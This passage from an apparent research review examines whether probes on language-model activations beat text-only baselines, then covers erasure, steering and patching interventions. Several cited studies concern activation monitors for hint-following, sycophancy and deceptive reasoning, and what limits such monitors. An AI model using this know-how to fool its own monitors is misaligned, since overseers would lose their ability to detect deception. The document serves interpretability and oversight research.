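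*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports that probes on six language models separated 96 short scenes from neutral ones with an AUC of 1.000. The scenes were written without emotion words; one describes a table set for two with a photograph and a small urn. Keeman concludes that the models do more than spot keywords. This conclusion is weakened because the check for leftover cues relied on lists of emotion and sentiment words, which omit "urn" even though it often appears near words about death. The probes also reached their ceiling in early layers, as one would expect if the input embeddings already carried much of the signal. Static vectors would be a stricter baseline for the same scenes.

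Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, compared activations with both token embeddings and word counts. They took 400 short descriptions for each of ten emotions, averaged the vectors over all tokens at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained linear probes to classify the emotion. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data and tested on 800 other descriptions.

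| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Activations, shuffled training labels | 10.6 |
| Token embeddings (layer 0) | 54.5 |
| Weighted word counts | 54.6 |
| Activations, layer 11 | 63.6 |

The nine-point gap is well outside chance variation, which is under two points for each score. But token embeddings alone achieve 83% of layer 11's improvement over random guessing. A paper that compared layer 11 only with the 10% chance level would report a gain of almost 54 points, most of which requires no attention or feed-forward layer.

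The gain also varies between pairs of emotions. Activations beat word counts by about nine points at distinguishing "devastated" from "sad", and by more than ten at distinguishing "furious" from "grateful", but did slightly worse at distinguishing "afraid" from "terrified". As with places and dates, the extra accuracy is not concentrated in the finest distinctions.

### Two readings of the remaining gap

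Llama-2 beats every static representation of places, and Barenholtz differs from Gurnee and Tegmark mainly over what such an advantage would mean. On one reading, the transformer has better word associations. It identifies the entity a name refers to and combines what its training text associated with that entity, so it puts more items in the right country. The entity vectors support this reading, because supplying the entity's identity closes much of the gap. On the other reading, the transformer has a different kind of representation, which relates positions spatially regardless of the words that surround the names. Barenholtz leaves both possibilities open and doesn't claim that language models lack a world model.

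Gurnee and Tegmark offer evidence for the second reading besides accuracy. Their probes largely carried over between types of entity. When they held out all places of one type, the proximity error in Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model doesn't seem to store the latitudes of cities and lakes in unrelated ways. They also found single neurons whose activity tracks location or date, although no one had trained them to do so. Fixing one such neuron at different values in Llama-2-7B changed the decade the model predicted for the release of a song, film or book. This shows that the model uses information about dates, but a neuron that gathered associations with a period could have the same effect.

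Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture about the structure falls between the two readings. They suspect that models store a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent each place as a combination of the nearest ones. A coarse mesh would sort places well by country but order them less well within each country, which is much of what Barenholtz observed. Gurnee and Tegmark regard maps and timelines as "basic ingredients" of a model of dynamics rather than as such a model.

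The comparison also has limits. The largest transformer Barenholtz tested has 7 billion parameters, while the strongest claims concern much larger models. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so it probably understates what associations can do. The separation of shared from unshared information was linear. The emotion stories came from a replication, not the original study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

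Barenholtz proposes reporting both the size and the kind of advantage that activations have over static vectors, and testing cases where word associations conflict with the facts. For example, in a passage about a Norwegian family living in Brazil, a location read from associations should be biased toward Norway. Labels that change over time allow a sharper test. Two passages can contain exactly the same words, but with a cup moving from the shelf to the table in one and from the table to the shelf in the other. Their averaged static vectors are identical, so no probe on those averages can distinguish the cup's final locations. A probe on activations that succeeds has information about word order, but a fair baseline would also have to receive the words in sequence, as with the Othello moves.

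## Text-only predictors of what a model will do next

A model's later output depends on its weights as well as on the text so far, unlike the cup's final location in such a passage, which doesn't depend on any language model. Given the same opening, one model may continue with a quarrel and another with a storm. Because a model computes its activations from both the text and its own weights, they may give a probe information that a separate text encoder, with different weights, does not.

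A text-only predictor measures how much of a model's later output can be predicted without its activations. Several studies report that activations contain information about output the model has not yet produced. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) recovered information about several later tokens from a single hidden state. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) used activations on the prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length. But a reader can sometimes predict length from the prompt alone, since a request for a detailed proof, for example, usually gets a long answer.

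### What the weights add and what sampling removes

Let $X$ be the text so far, $W$ the model's weights, $A$ an activation and $Y$ a property of the later output. The data-processing inequality rules out any gain from the activation only for an observer who knows the weights. For an observer who doesn't, the activation can add something to the text:

$$I(Y;A\mid X,W)=0,\qquad I(Y;A\mid X)\ge 0$$

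Training a text predictor on one model's stories narrows this difference. The predictor can learn that the model often follows an argument with a reconciliation, even though the encoder that supplies its vectors has no access to the model's weights. A few hundred stories are enough to learn common patterns, but not how the model responds to every particular passage. The gap between predictions from activations and from text therefore depends partly on how many examples the text predictor was trained on. The best text-only predictor would be a copy of the model, run many times from the same point in the story to count how often each outcome occurs.

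Random sampling limits every predictor, including one that receives the activations. If the model has a 70% chance of writing a quarrel next, no prediction made before the draw can be right more than 70% of the time in such cases. Over several events the uncertainty builds up. Suppose that events come in two equally common types and that each event has the same type as the one before with probability 0.8. The best possible accuracy for the event $h$ steps ahead is then

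$$\frac{1+0.6^{h}}{2}$$

This gives 80% for the next event and 68%, 61% and 56% for the three after it. The decline comes entirely from choices the model has not yet made, so a falling curve doesn't show how far ahead the model computes.

### Events in stories not yet written

Jung and colleagues compared activations with several text predictors that received the same part of each story. They gave four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) the prompt "Write a long story" and kept 500 stories from each. The 2,000 stories contained 23,355 labeled events, about 12 per story. In a check on 30 stories, a majority of three human readers accepted 92% of the events.

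The probes predicted the kind of change in the next event, the one after that, and so on. One of the two main text baselines was an embedding of all the text so far. For the other, the researchers split the text at the end of each completed event, embedded the pieces separately and averaged the embeddings. They also tried an embedding of the last three sentences, word counts, and the story's length so far in sentences and tokens. The table shows the average precision for the next event, taken as a mean over the three kinds of change.

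| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |
| Length so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Word counts | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
| Embedding of last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Embedding of all text so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average of embedded pieces | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
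| Activations | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |

Activations beat the better of the two main baselines by 0.041 in Qwen, 0.081 in Gemma and Mistral, and 0.090 in OLMo, all significant after correction for multiple tests. The embedding of the last three sentences predicts better than both baselines in every model but Gemma. Activations still beat the best text predictor for each model by 0.034 to 0.081. The two length numbers alone, which require no understanding of the story, achieve between a quarter and two-fifths of the activations' improvement over a constant guess.

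The lead over text disappears beyond the next event. Gemma shows the contrast most clearly:

| Events ahead | Activations minus constant guess | Activations minus better main text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.181 | −0.014 |
| 4 | 0.160 | −0.022 |
| 5 | 0.155 | −0.020 |
| 6 | 0.104 | −0.043 |

For average precision, a constant guess is the equivalent of always naming the most common class. Activations predict events significantly better than this baseline for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma. A study with only this baseline could have reported that language models look four to nine events ahead. But activations do not predict significantly better than text embeddings at two or more events ahead in any model. In Mistral, the embeddings score 0.057 higher at five events ahead, and their lead is significant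 in one of the two comparisons.

Using a constant guess as the baseline makes a probe seem to predict further ahead, because stories are consistent in what changes. Relationships keep changing in a family drama, and the outer world keeps changing in an adventure. Any representation that distinguishes the two kinds of story can therefore predict distant events better than a constant guess can, and the kind of story is usually clear from the text so far.

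Jung and colleagues note that text may contain the same information in a form their linear probes could not extract. An encoder trained further on each model's stories might close the gap at the next event too. Events are only 344 characters apart on average, so part of the activations' advantage may come from information about the next few words rather than about the event as a whole.

### Decisions and reasoning steps

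The baseline's input matters even more when a model reasons in writing before it acts. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the language model Qwen3-8B decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier using word counts from the conversation reached 0.631, a difference within the variation between data splits. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976.

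That last figure has no matching baseline, because the word-count classifier received only the conversation. The probe was applied after the model had also written out its reasoning, and activations at that point can encode what the reasoning says. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and jumped only at the end. Mendi and Bent infer that the decision forms late, but the AUC would also jump if the closing sentences simply stated the decision. Word counts taken from the reasoning itself would help tell these explanations apart. Mendi and Bent raise the same problem of information leaking from the text for a related probe, which predicts the model's stated reason for speaking.

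They also trained a version of the model to answer at once, without reasoning. A probe on the prompt predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.997, against 0.621 for word counts from the same prompt. The decision is the next token, so the final layers have to contain it in a readable form for the model to produce it. The gap shows that word counts are a poor substitute for the model's weights, but it isn't evidence of foresight.

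Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, gave their text baselines more information. They studied which steps in a model's solution to a math problem are necessary, meaning that the model no longer reaches the right answer without them. The probe received activations from one step, which can depend only on the text up to that point, but whether the step matters depends on what the model writes later.

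On one set of competition problems, probes on five models classified reasoning steps as necessary or removable with 80.0% to 82.5% accuracy, on data with equal numbers of each. When the model processed each step alone, without the problem or the earlier reasoning, accuracy fell to between 57% and 73%. Word counts, sentence embeddings and ModernBERT, a fine-tuned text encoder, all did worse than the activations with full context, though ModernBERT improved when it also received the context. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to judge each step, was right at most 60% of the time.

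Some of this advantage may come from the study's design. The probes were trained on thousands of labeled examples, while Gemini had none. The researchers identified the necessary steps using gradients from the same model that supplied the activations, though they also ran a check with other labels. They apparently split steps from the same problem between the training and test sets, which can favor probes with access to the context. They also report the best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training, which slightly inflates the scores of every trained method.

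### Another model as the text reader

A second language model makes a stronger text-only predictor than a small encoder. It processes the same text about as well as the first model, but its activations come from different weights. If the second model's activations predict the first model's behavior as well as the first model's own activations do, then the first model's activations contain no information about what it will do next that another model couldn't get from the text.

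Nikankin and colleagues passed each model's reasoning through the other models and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes were as accurate as probes on the model that had written the reasoning. Their advantage over ModernBERT and word counts therefore comes from how well a large language model represents mathematical text, not from access to the computation that produced it. Probes on activations from a randomly initialized network were less accurate, but still better than chance.

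Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, found the same at the start of generation. A diffusion language model begins with a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over many steps (128 in this study). Probes on two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, predicted whether the finished answer would be correct. Chiu and Liu compared them with a probe on the prompt activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time.

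| Task | Qwen-2.5, prompt only (AUC) | LLaDA, first step (AUC) | Dream, first step (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| School mathematics | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Programming | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Science questions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Qwen's activations do nearly as well on most tasks, so the first-step signal mostly reflects how hard the prompt is. In another test that supports this, Chiu and Liu started each JSON problem from five random seeds, used the probe to pick the most promising start, and finished only that answer. The share of correct answers did not improve, so although the probe could tell hard problems from easy ones, it could not tell which attempt at a problem was better.

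On the three tasks other than JSON, the AUC rose by a further 0.08 to 0.11 as the models filled in their answers. The partly written answer is also text, so this rise should be compared with a baseline that uses it. Chiu and Liu trained a classifier on the answer's length, its formatting and, for science questions, the chosen letter. The probe beat this classifier in seven of eight cases, with an average margin of 0.12 across all eight. But these features leave out nearly all of the answer's content, and a language model reading the same answer would be a much stronger baseline.

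A probe on one model's activations may predict another model's success simply because the two models usually succeed on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its own activations, those of two other language models, or vectors from a large text encoder. Over all questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. The models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of the factual questions, so the researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models differed. A model's own activations now had a small advantage on factual questions, but none on mathematics. When the analysis included a larger fourth model, the factual advantage for the original three ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged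 over layers. It was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth.

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models hold private information about which facts they can recall. The direction of the result supports this, but its size is hard to interpret. On questions where the models differ, any sign that the other model will succeed favors the wrong prediction, so this test penalizes the outside probe for using it. The lead therefore reflects private information in both models. The full set of questions is a better measure of how much a model's own activations would add in practice, and there they add little.

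In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the weights the same and changed the text instead. Four models judged who was in the wrong in anecdotes from an online forum, after a user had hinted at an answer. When a model followed the hint, a monitor predicted whether the model would have answered differently without it. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had computed. Other monitors, trained the same way, used what the model computed when it processed an altered transcript.

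| What the model processed | AUC across four models |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased anecdote | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Same words, packed into one message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Same conversation, with an added system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Original conversation | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The original computation gave the best predictions in every model, but it beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. Processing the same words in another format with the same weights recovered most of the predictive information. Oldfield and colleagues obtained their "original" activations by replaying the transcript through the model, with near-identical results. The original computation helped more when paraphrasing the anecdote changed the correct label, which suggests that those cases depend on exact wording.

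### When word counts are nearly enough

Training a second large model takes a lot of compute, while a word-count classifier can be trained in seconds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that uses the wording and simple features of the question.

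Some activation probes barely outperform text-only classifiers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recognize responses that flatter the user or give in to them. For Gemma-3-12B, a classifier using word counts from the responses reached an AUC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on matters of opinion, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, word counts reached 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probe. These classifiers were given the finished response, so they recognized the behavior rather than predicting it. Ashuach and colleagues found something similar for prediction. When they reduced each question to its nouns and names, the activations on this list still supported much of the probe's performance on factual questions, since a model's success depends heavily on how familiar the subject is.

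Word counts can also fail completely. *The Point of No Return* (2026) used probes to find the sentence at which a model's written reasoning commits it to a deceptive or an honest course. Predictions from word counts were near chance, whether the counts covered the latest sentence or all the reasoning so far, while activations gave useful predictions. The researchers trained on some environments and tested on another, which is hard for word counts because vocabulary learned in one setting may not occur in the next. A pretrained network represents different words for similar things in similar ways. A text embedding would have the same advantage, so it would be a fairer baseline.

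### The model's own confidence

The probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token can also serve as a baseline, since they are available at every position without a probe. A probe that predicts errors may only be detecting uncertainty already reflected in those probabilities.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's success this explains. The target was the loss on each token of a text, meaning how improbable the model had found the token that actually came next. Carmichael ranked all the values, then removed from both the probe's score $s$ and the loss $\ell$ whatever a linear regression could predict from two controls $c$, the model's highest token probability and the length of the activation vector. The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains:

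$$\rho_{\text{partial}}=\mathrm{corr}\big(r_{s\mid c},\,r_{\ell\mid c}\big)$$

In GPT-2, the two original controls reduced the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Adding a control for output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, reduced it further to 0.211. Across 14 models, the two original controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation, with a range of 44% to 76%.

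As a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small network to predict the loss from the activations of the final layer, from which the model computes its output, and removed that network's predictions as well. The probe on a middle layer still carried extra information in some models, but almost none in others. Model size alone did not explain the difference. In the Pythia family, three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10 before the final-layer control, while six other configurations had between 0.21 and 0.38.

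Other studies find that confidence explains much of a probe's score, but not all of it. In Oldfield and colleagues' test, the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 by itself. A model that only narrowly prefers the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. The measure's AUC dropped by as much as 0.275 in the cases that changed under paraphrasing. Chiu and Liu's probes beat a classifier that used only the entropy and highest probabilities of the output by about 0.10 on average.

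Jung and colleagues' comparison has no baseline that receives the next-token probabilities along with the text. Such a baseline would show how much of the next-event advantage comes from cues in those probabilities. For example, when an event has just ended and the most likely next word is another character's name, a change in a relationship becomes more probable.

### Planning or a by-product

Even if a probe on activations outperforms every text-only predictor, the result does not show why the activations contain the extra information. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something now for later positions to use. In "breadcrumbs", it computes only what helps with the current token, and the same features happen to be useful later. For example, representing a character's jealousy helps the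 network predict the next word. It also helps a probe predict a quarrel two paragraphs later, although the network may not have computed anything about a quarrel.

Dong and colleagues call what their probes find "planning". Jung and colleagues more cautiously say their results are compatible with a loose kind of planning, in which the state of the story limits what can plausibly follow, but which need not involve any computation dedicated to the future. Rofin and colleagues' Othello results show that training can also favor features that aren't needed to predict the next token, so we can't assume that what the probes find is just a by-product of next-token prediction either.

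Comparing activations with text baselines doesn't show which of these views is right. When an embedding predicts as well as the activations, the continuation was foreseeable from the text, but that could also be true of a model that plans conventional stories. When the activations predict better, the model may still use the extra information only for the next token. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors could also predict, from a conversation without a hint, whether a hint would have changed the answer, and the original activations again gave the best results. The model could hardly have been planning its response to a hint it never received. More likely, the activations reflect how strongly it favors its current answer.

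Jung and colleagues also changed the activations. They added the direction that their probe used to predict a change in relationships to one layer of OLMo, from the end of the prompt through every token of the story. For other stories, they subtracted the direction or added a random one instead. Each condition had 100 stories at each of six strengths. The table shows the change in the average share of relationship events, in percentage points, compared with unaltered stories.

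| Strength | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The direction clearly influences what OLMo writes. But the researchers applied it throughout the story, so it works more like a standing instruction to write about relationships than a change to one planned event. As a side effect, adding it at strength 16 lowered the share of events that change a character's inner state by 7 percentage points and the share that change the outer world by 10. At strength 32, seven of the 100 stories contained no recognizable events.

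The same method failed in Gemma, whose activations had given the best predictions. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of relationship events at the higher strengths. At the two highest strengths, every altered story became degenerate text. A probe's accuracy in predicting the next event is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction can control the story. Jung and colleagues cite a stricter standard for evidence of planning from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), which requires an intervention to change both the later outcome and the text that prepares for it.

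## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe reads

A study that compares probes on activations and embeddings can lead to three claims, from weakest to strongest: a probe can decode a property from the activations, the network's layers made the property decodable, and the network's output depends on the property. Higher probe accuracy on the activations than on the embeddings can support the second claim, given the right controls. It can't support the third, because the comparison ignores everything the network does after the probed layer. To test the third claim, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

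### A prediction that the network ignores

A small constructed network shows how a property can be decodable thanks to the network's layers and still go unused. The network receives two bits about a lamp: $a$ is 1 if the lamp is on, and $b$ is 1 if someone is pressing its switch. Its only task is to report whether the lamp is on now. The residual stream has four entries and starts as $(a,b,0,0)$. One feed-forward unit $h$ writes to the third entry, and the output depends on the first and fourth:

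$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad x=(a,b,h,0),\qquad \text{output}=x_1+2x_4$$

The network answers "on" if the output is above 0.5. Nothing writes to the fourth entry, so the output normally equals $a$.

Pressing the switch reverses the lamp, so the lamp's next state is the exclusive or of $a$ and $b$. As in the negation example, a linear probe can't compute this from the embedding, but the feed-forward layer lets it do so exactly from the activations, as $x_1+x_2-2x_3$. A probing study would therefore find a large gap between the activations and the embedding. Yet the output ignores $x_3$, so the network would give the same answers without it.

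In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. In one recurrent network, a probe still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the static word vectors that the network started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy was only about 63%.

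### Erasing what the probe reads

To erase a probe's direction, a researcher scales its weight vector to length 1, giving $\hat w$, and removes the activation's component along it while the model runs:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

The later layers then process $x'$ as usual. A drop in performance suggests that the model needed the property, and no drop suggests that it didn't, but either conclusion can be wrong.

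In the lamp network, the probe's direction is $(1,1,-2,0)$, which overlaps with the entry that stores the lamp's present state. Erasing this direction lowers the output by 1/6 whenever the lamp's next state is "on", even though the network does not use the next state. In a network with a narrower decision margin, a drop of this size could change the answer.

*Refit the Probe* illustrates the opposite error with a network that stores a property $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, erasing its direction leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the network relies on the second copy, it performs as well as before, which wrongly suggests that it doesn't use $y$. In 58 of the paper's 60 small networks trained to track a changing state, a probe refitted after the erasure scored within 0.02 of the original.

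Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already dealt with such copies by erasing repeatedly. They trained a probe, erased its directions, trained another on what remained, and continued until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. They did this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word, which it had done 94% of the time before any erasure. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

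| Erased property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe can read the start of a phrase from BERT's last layer, but erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample. They also consider grammatical relations important for word prediction, but the evidence is weak because the erasure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

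Erasing a property can also remove whatever is correlated with it. Researchers checked for this by giving BERT the erased labels back and retraining its output layer. Performance recovered fully for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too.

Belinkov contrasts these findings with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted a language model's activations to improve a probe's reading of whether a verb's subject was singular or plural. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement, and they concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. The results are compatible, since a model may use some of the properties a probe can read and not others.

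Erasing directions repeatedly can reverse the conclusion drawn from erasing only one. On two of the tasks in *Refit the Probe*, erasing a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the networks' performance above chance. Erasing the whole set of directions removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. In one network from the remaining combination, erasing the whole set left a new probe at chance but did not reduce the network's performance, so that network did not need a linearly readable version of the state at that layer.

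A probe may read a property best at one layer while interventions have the largest effect at another, as in Baldwin's tests on Othello-GPT. In a version of the language model Pythia-160M fine-tuned to track nested brackets, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but erasing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.

An unchanged output is therefore informative only if a new probe fails to decode the property after the erasure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) draws no causal conclusion from unchanged behavior, because the property was still decodable. A changed output needs other checks. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also erases a direction that failed its earlier validation. If erasing this direction also changed the model's behavior, the erasure would be disturbing the model in some general way.

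*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) finds that all the leading methods it compares trade off completeness (how fully they change the target property) against selectivity (how well they preserve other properties). This selectivity is different from the one measured with random labels. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) combines the two scores, $C$ and $S$, into a reliability score of $2CS/(C+S)$, so an intervention that completely removes the target property but destroys all the others scores zero.

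A single probe can also combine features that the model uses with features it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Removing 16 features that aligned with the probe and, judging by the output's gradient, strongly affected the output changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that only aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Every answer was still a valid "true" or "false", so the changes did not come from a general breakdown.

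The difference is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the more effective group for its influence on the output. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with a slightly larger group, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The probe's weights were still a poor guide to which features mattered most.

### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, $x'=x+\alpha\hat w$, to see whether the output changes as it should if the property had changed. Unlike erasure, which tests whether the model needs a property, steering tests whether changing the property is enough to change the output. The interventions on Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" directions, the Sokoban agent's plans and OLMo's stories all used steering.

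Steering can succeed on a property that the network does not use. In the lamp network, adding the probe's vector $(1,1,-2,0)$ raises the first entry by 1, so the network outputs "on" for a lamp that is off. The added vector has simply overwritten the lamp's present state, but a researcher might conclude that the network uses the lamp's future state. Adding random vectors of the same length would reveal the error, because they change the output by about 2.7 on average (root mean square), compared with 1 for the probe's vector.

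The random-vector control is much easier to pass in a large network. With thousands of dimensions, a random vector barely overlaps with anything the output depends on, so any direction that partly overlaps with a feature the model uses will have a larger effect. A stricter control adds the direction of a different property that tends to occur with the target. If the target is a robot's upcoming movement, that property could be the current position of its arm.

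An intervention with a small strength $\alpha$ may have no effect even if the model uses the property, while a large $\alpha$ may produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. In their own tests of three common kinds of intervention, the altered activations differed measurably from natural ones even when the model behaved as intended. Researchers should therefore test several strengths in both directions and check at each strength whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

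Steering can also fail on a property the model does use, because later layers may restore the original value, as they partly did in Othello-GPT.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", that component helps it recall where the landmark is.

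It's also possible to swap only the part of the activation along a direction $v$ of length 1. With $A$ as the donor input and $B$ as the recipient, the new activation is

$$x_B'=x_B+\big(v\cdot x_A-v\cdot x_B\big)\,v$$

This version can produce a convincing false result, as the lamp network shows. When someone is pressing the switch, the third entry equals $a$, so it reveals whether the lamp is on, but it doesn't affect the output. The fourth entry is always zero in these cases, though changing it would affect the output. Let $v=(0,0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, and suppose we replace the component along $v$ in a case where the lamp is off with the component from a case where it is on. The activation changes from $(0,1,0,0)$ to $(0,1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the output rises from 0 to 1, which indicates that the lamp is on. The reverse swap works equally well.

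The network's answer normally comes from the first entry, although the swap makes it look as though the network stores the lamp's state along $v$. The swap created a new route by combining a direction that carries the information, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, with one that can affect the output, which they call dormant. Swapping along each direction separately reveals the illusion, because neither swap changes the answer.

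They found such directions in the feed-forward layers of real language models and expect them to be common, though they think swaps in the residual stream are less vulnerable. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues dispute how often this happens in practice, and cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can align any network with any algorithm. A successful swap is therefore weaker evidence if the researcher had to search for a complicated transformation to make it work.

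Even replacing part of one natural activation with part of another can produce an unnatural one. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but not if it activates a pathway that natural activations leave inactive.

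Swapping activations between inputs that share the property but differ in other ways is a useful control because it should leave the tested behavior unchanged. If swapping activations between inputs that differ in the property has no effect, the model may still use the property, since another layer or position may hold a copy or a normally inactive component may take over.

### Quantities that a transformer represents but does not pass on

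Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied these ideas to a task with a known formula. A transformer receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must give the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the formula gives $B^D=16$, then $N/B^D\approx15.94$, which rounds down to 15. The remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is also 15. If the transformer follows the formula, its activations should contain these intermediate results.

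They trained three ten-layer transformers from scratch, with $N$ up to 999 and $B$ from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out combinations of numbers and bases. Linear probes recovered every quantity in the formula. The table shows the layer where each probe did best, and how well a linear regression predicts the same quantity directly from $N$, $B$ and $D$. Layer 0 is the vector after the first block, not the token embedding.

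| Quantity | Best position and layer | R squared, activations | R squared, $N$, $B$ and $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Digit $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | Digit $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | Digit $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities also appear in roughly the order of the formula. But probes recovered the intermediate quantities from the same networks before training too, in some cases almost as well. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score for $B^D$ at layer 0, but at most 33% for the two quotients at the position of $D$, and up to 89% for the answer.

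To test whether the output uses these quantities, Darade and Thorat first stopped the output positions from attending to the position of $D$. Blocking this attention in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Blocking it in only the first two layers cut accuracy to 73%, and blocking it in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. The output therefore depends mainly on information taken from this position in the early layers.

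They then replaced what the output positions read from this position with what they read there in a donor input. Each donor input differed from the original in only one of the three numbers and had a different answer. If the output relied on $N/B^D$ from this position, a donor with a different $N$ should change the answer. If it relied on $B^D$, a donor with a different $B$ should change it.

| Donor differs in | Original answer (%) | Donor's answer (%) |
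|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100 | 0 |
| $B$ | 100 | 0 |
| $D$ | 0 | 99.84 |

The output depends on this position only through $D$. A probe reads $B^D$ there with an R squared of 1.00, but $B^D$ has no effect on the output through this position. Swapping in donors that differ in $D$ does change the answer, so the unchanged answers in the other two rows are not due to a failed swap.

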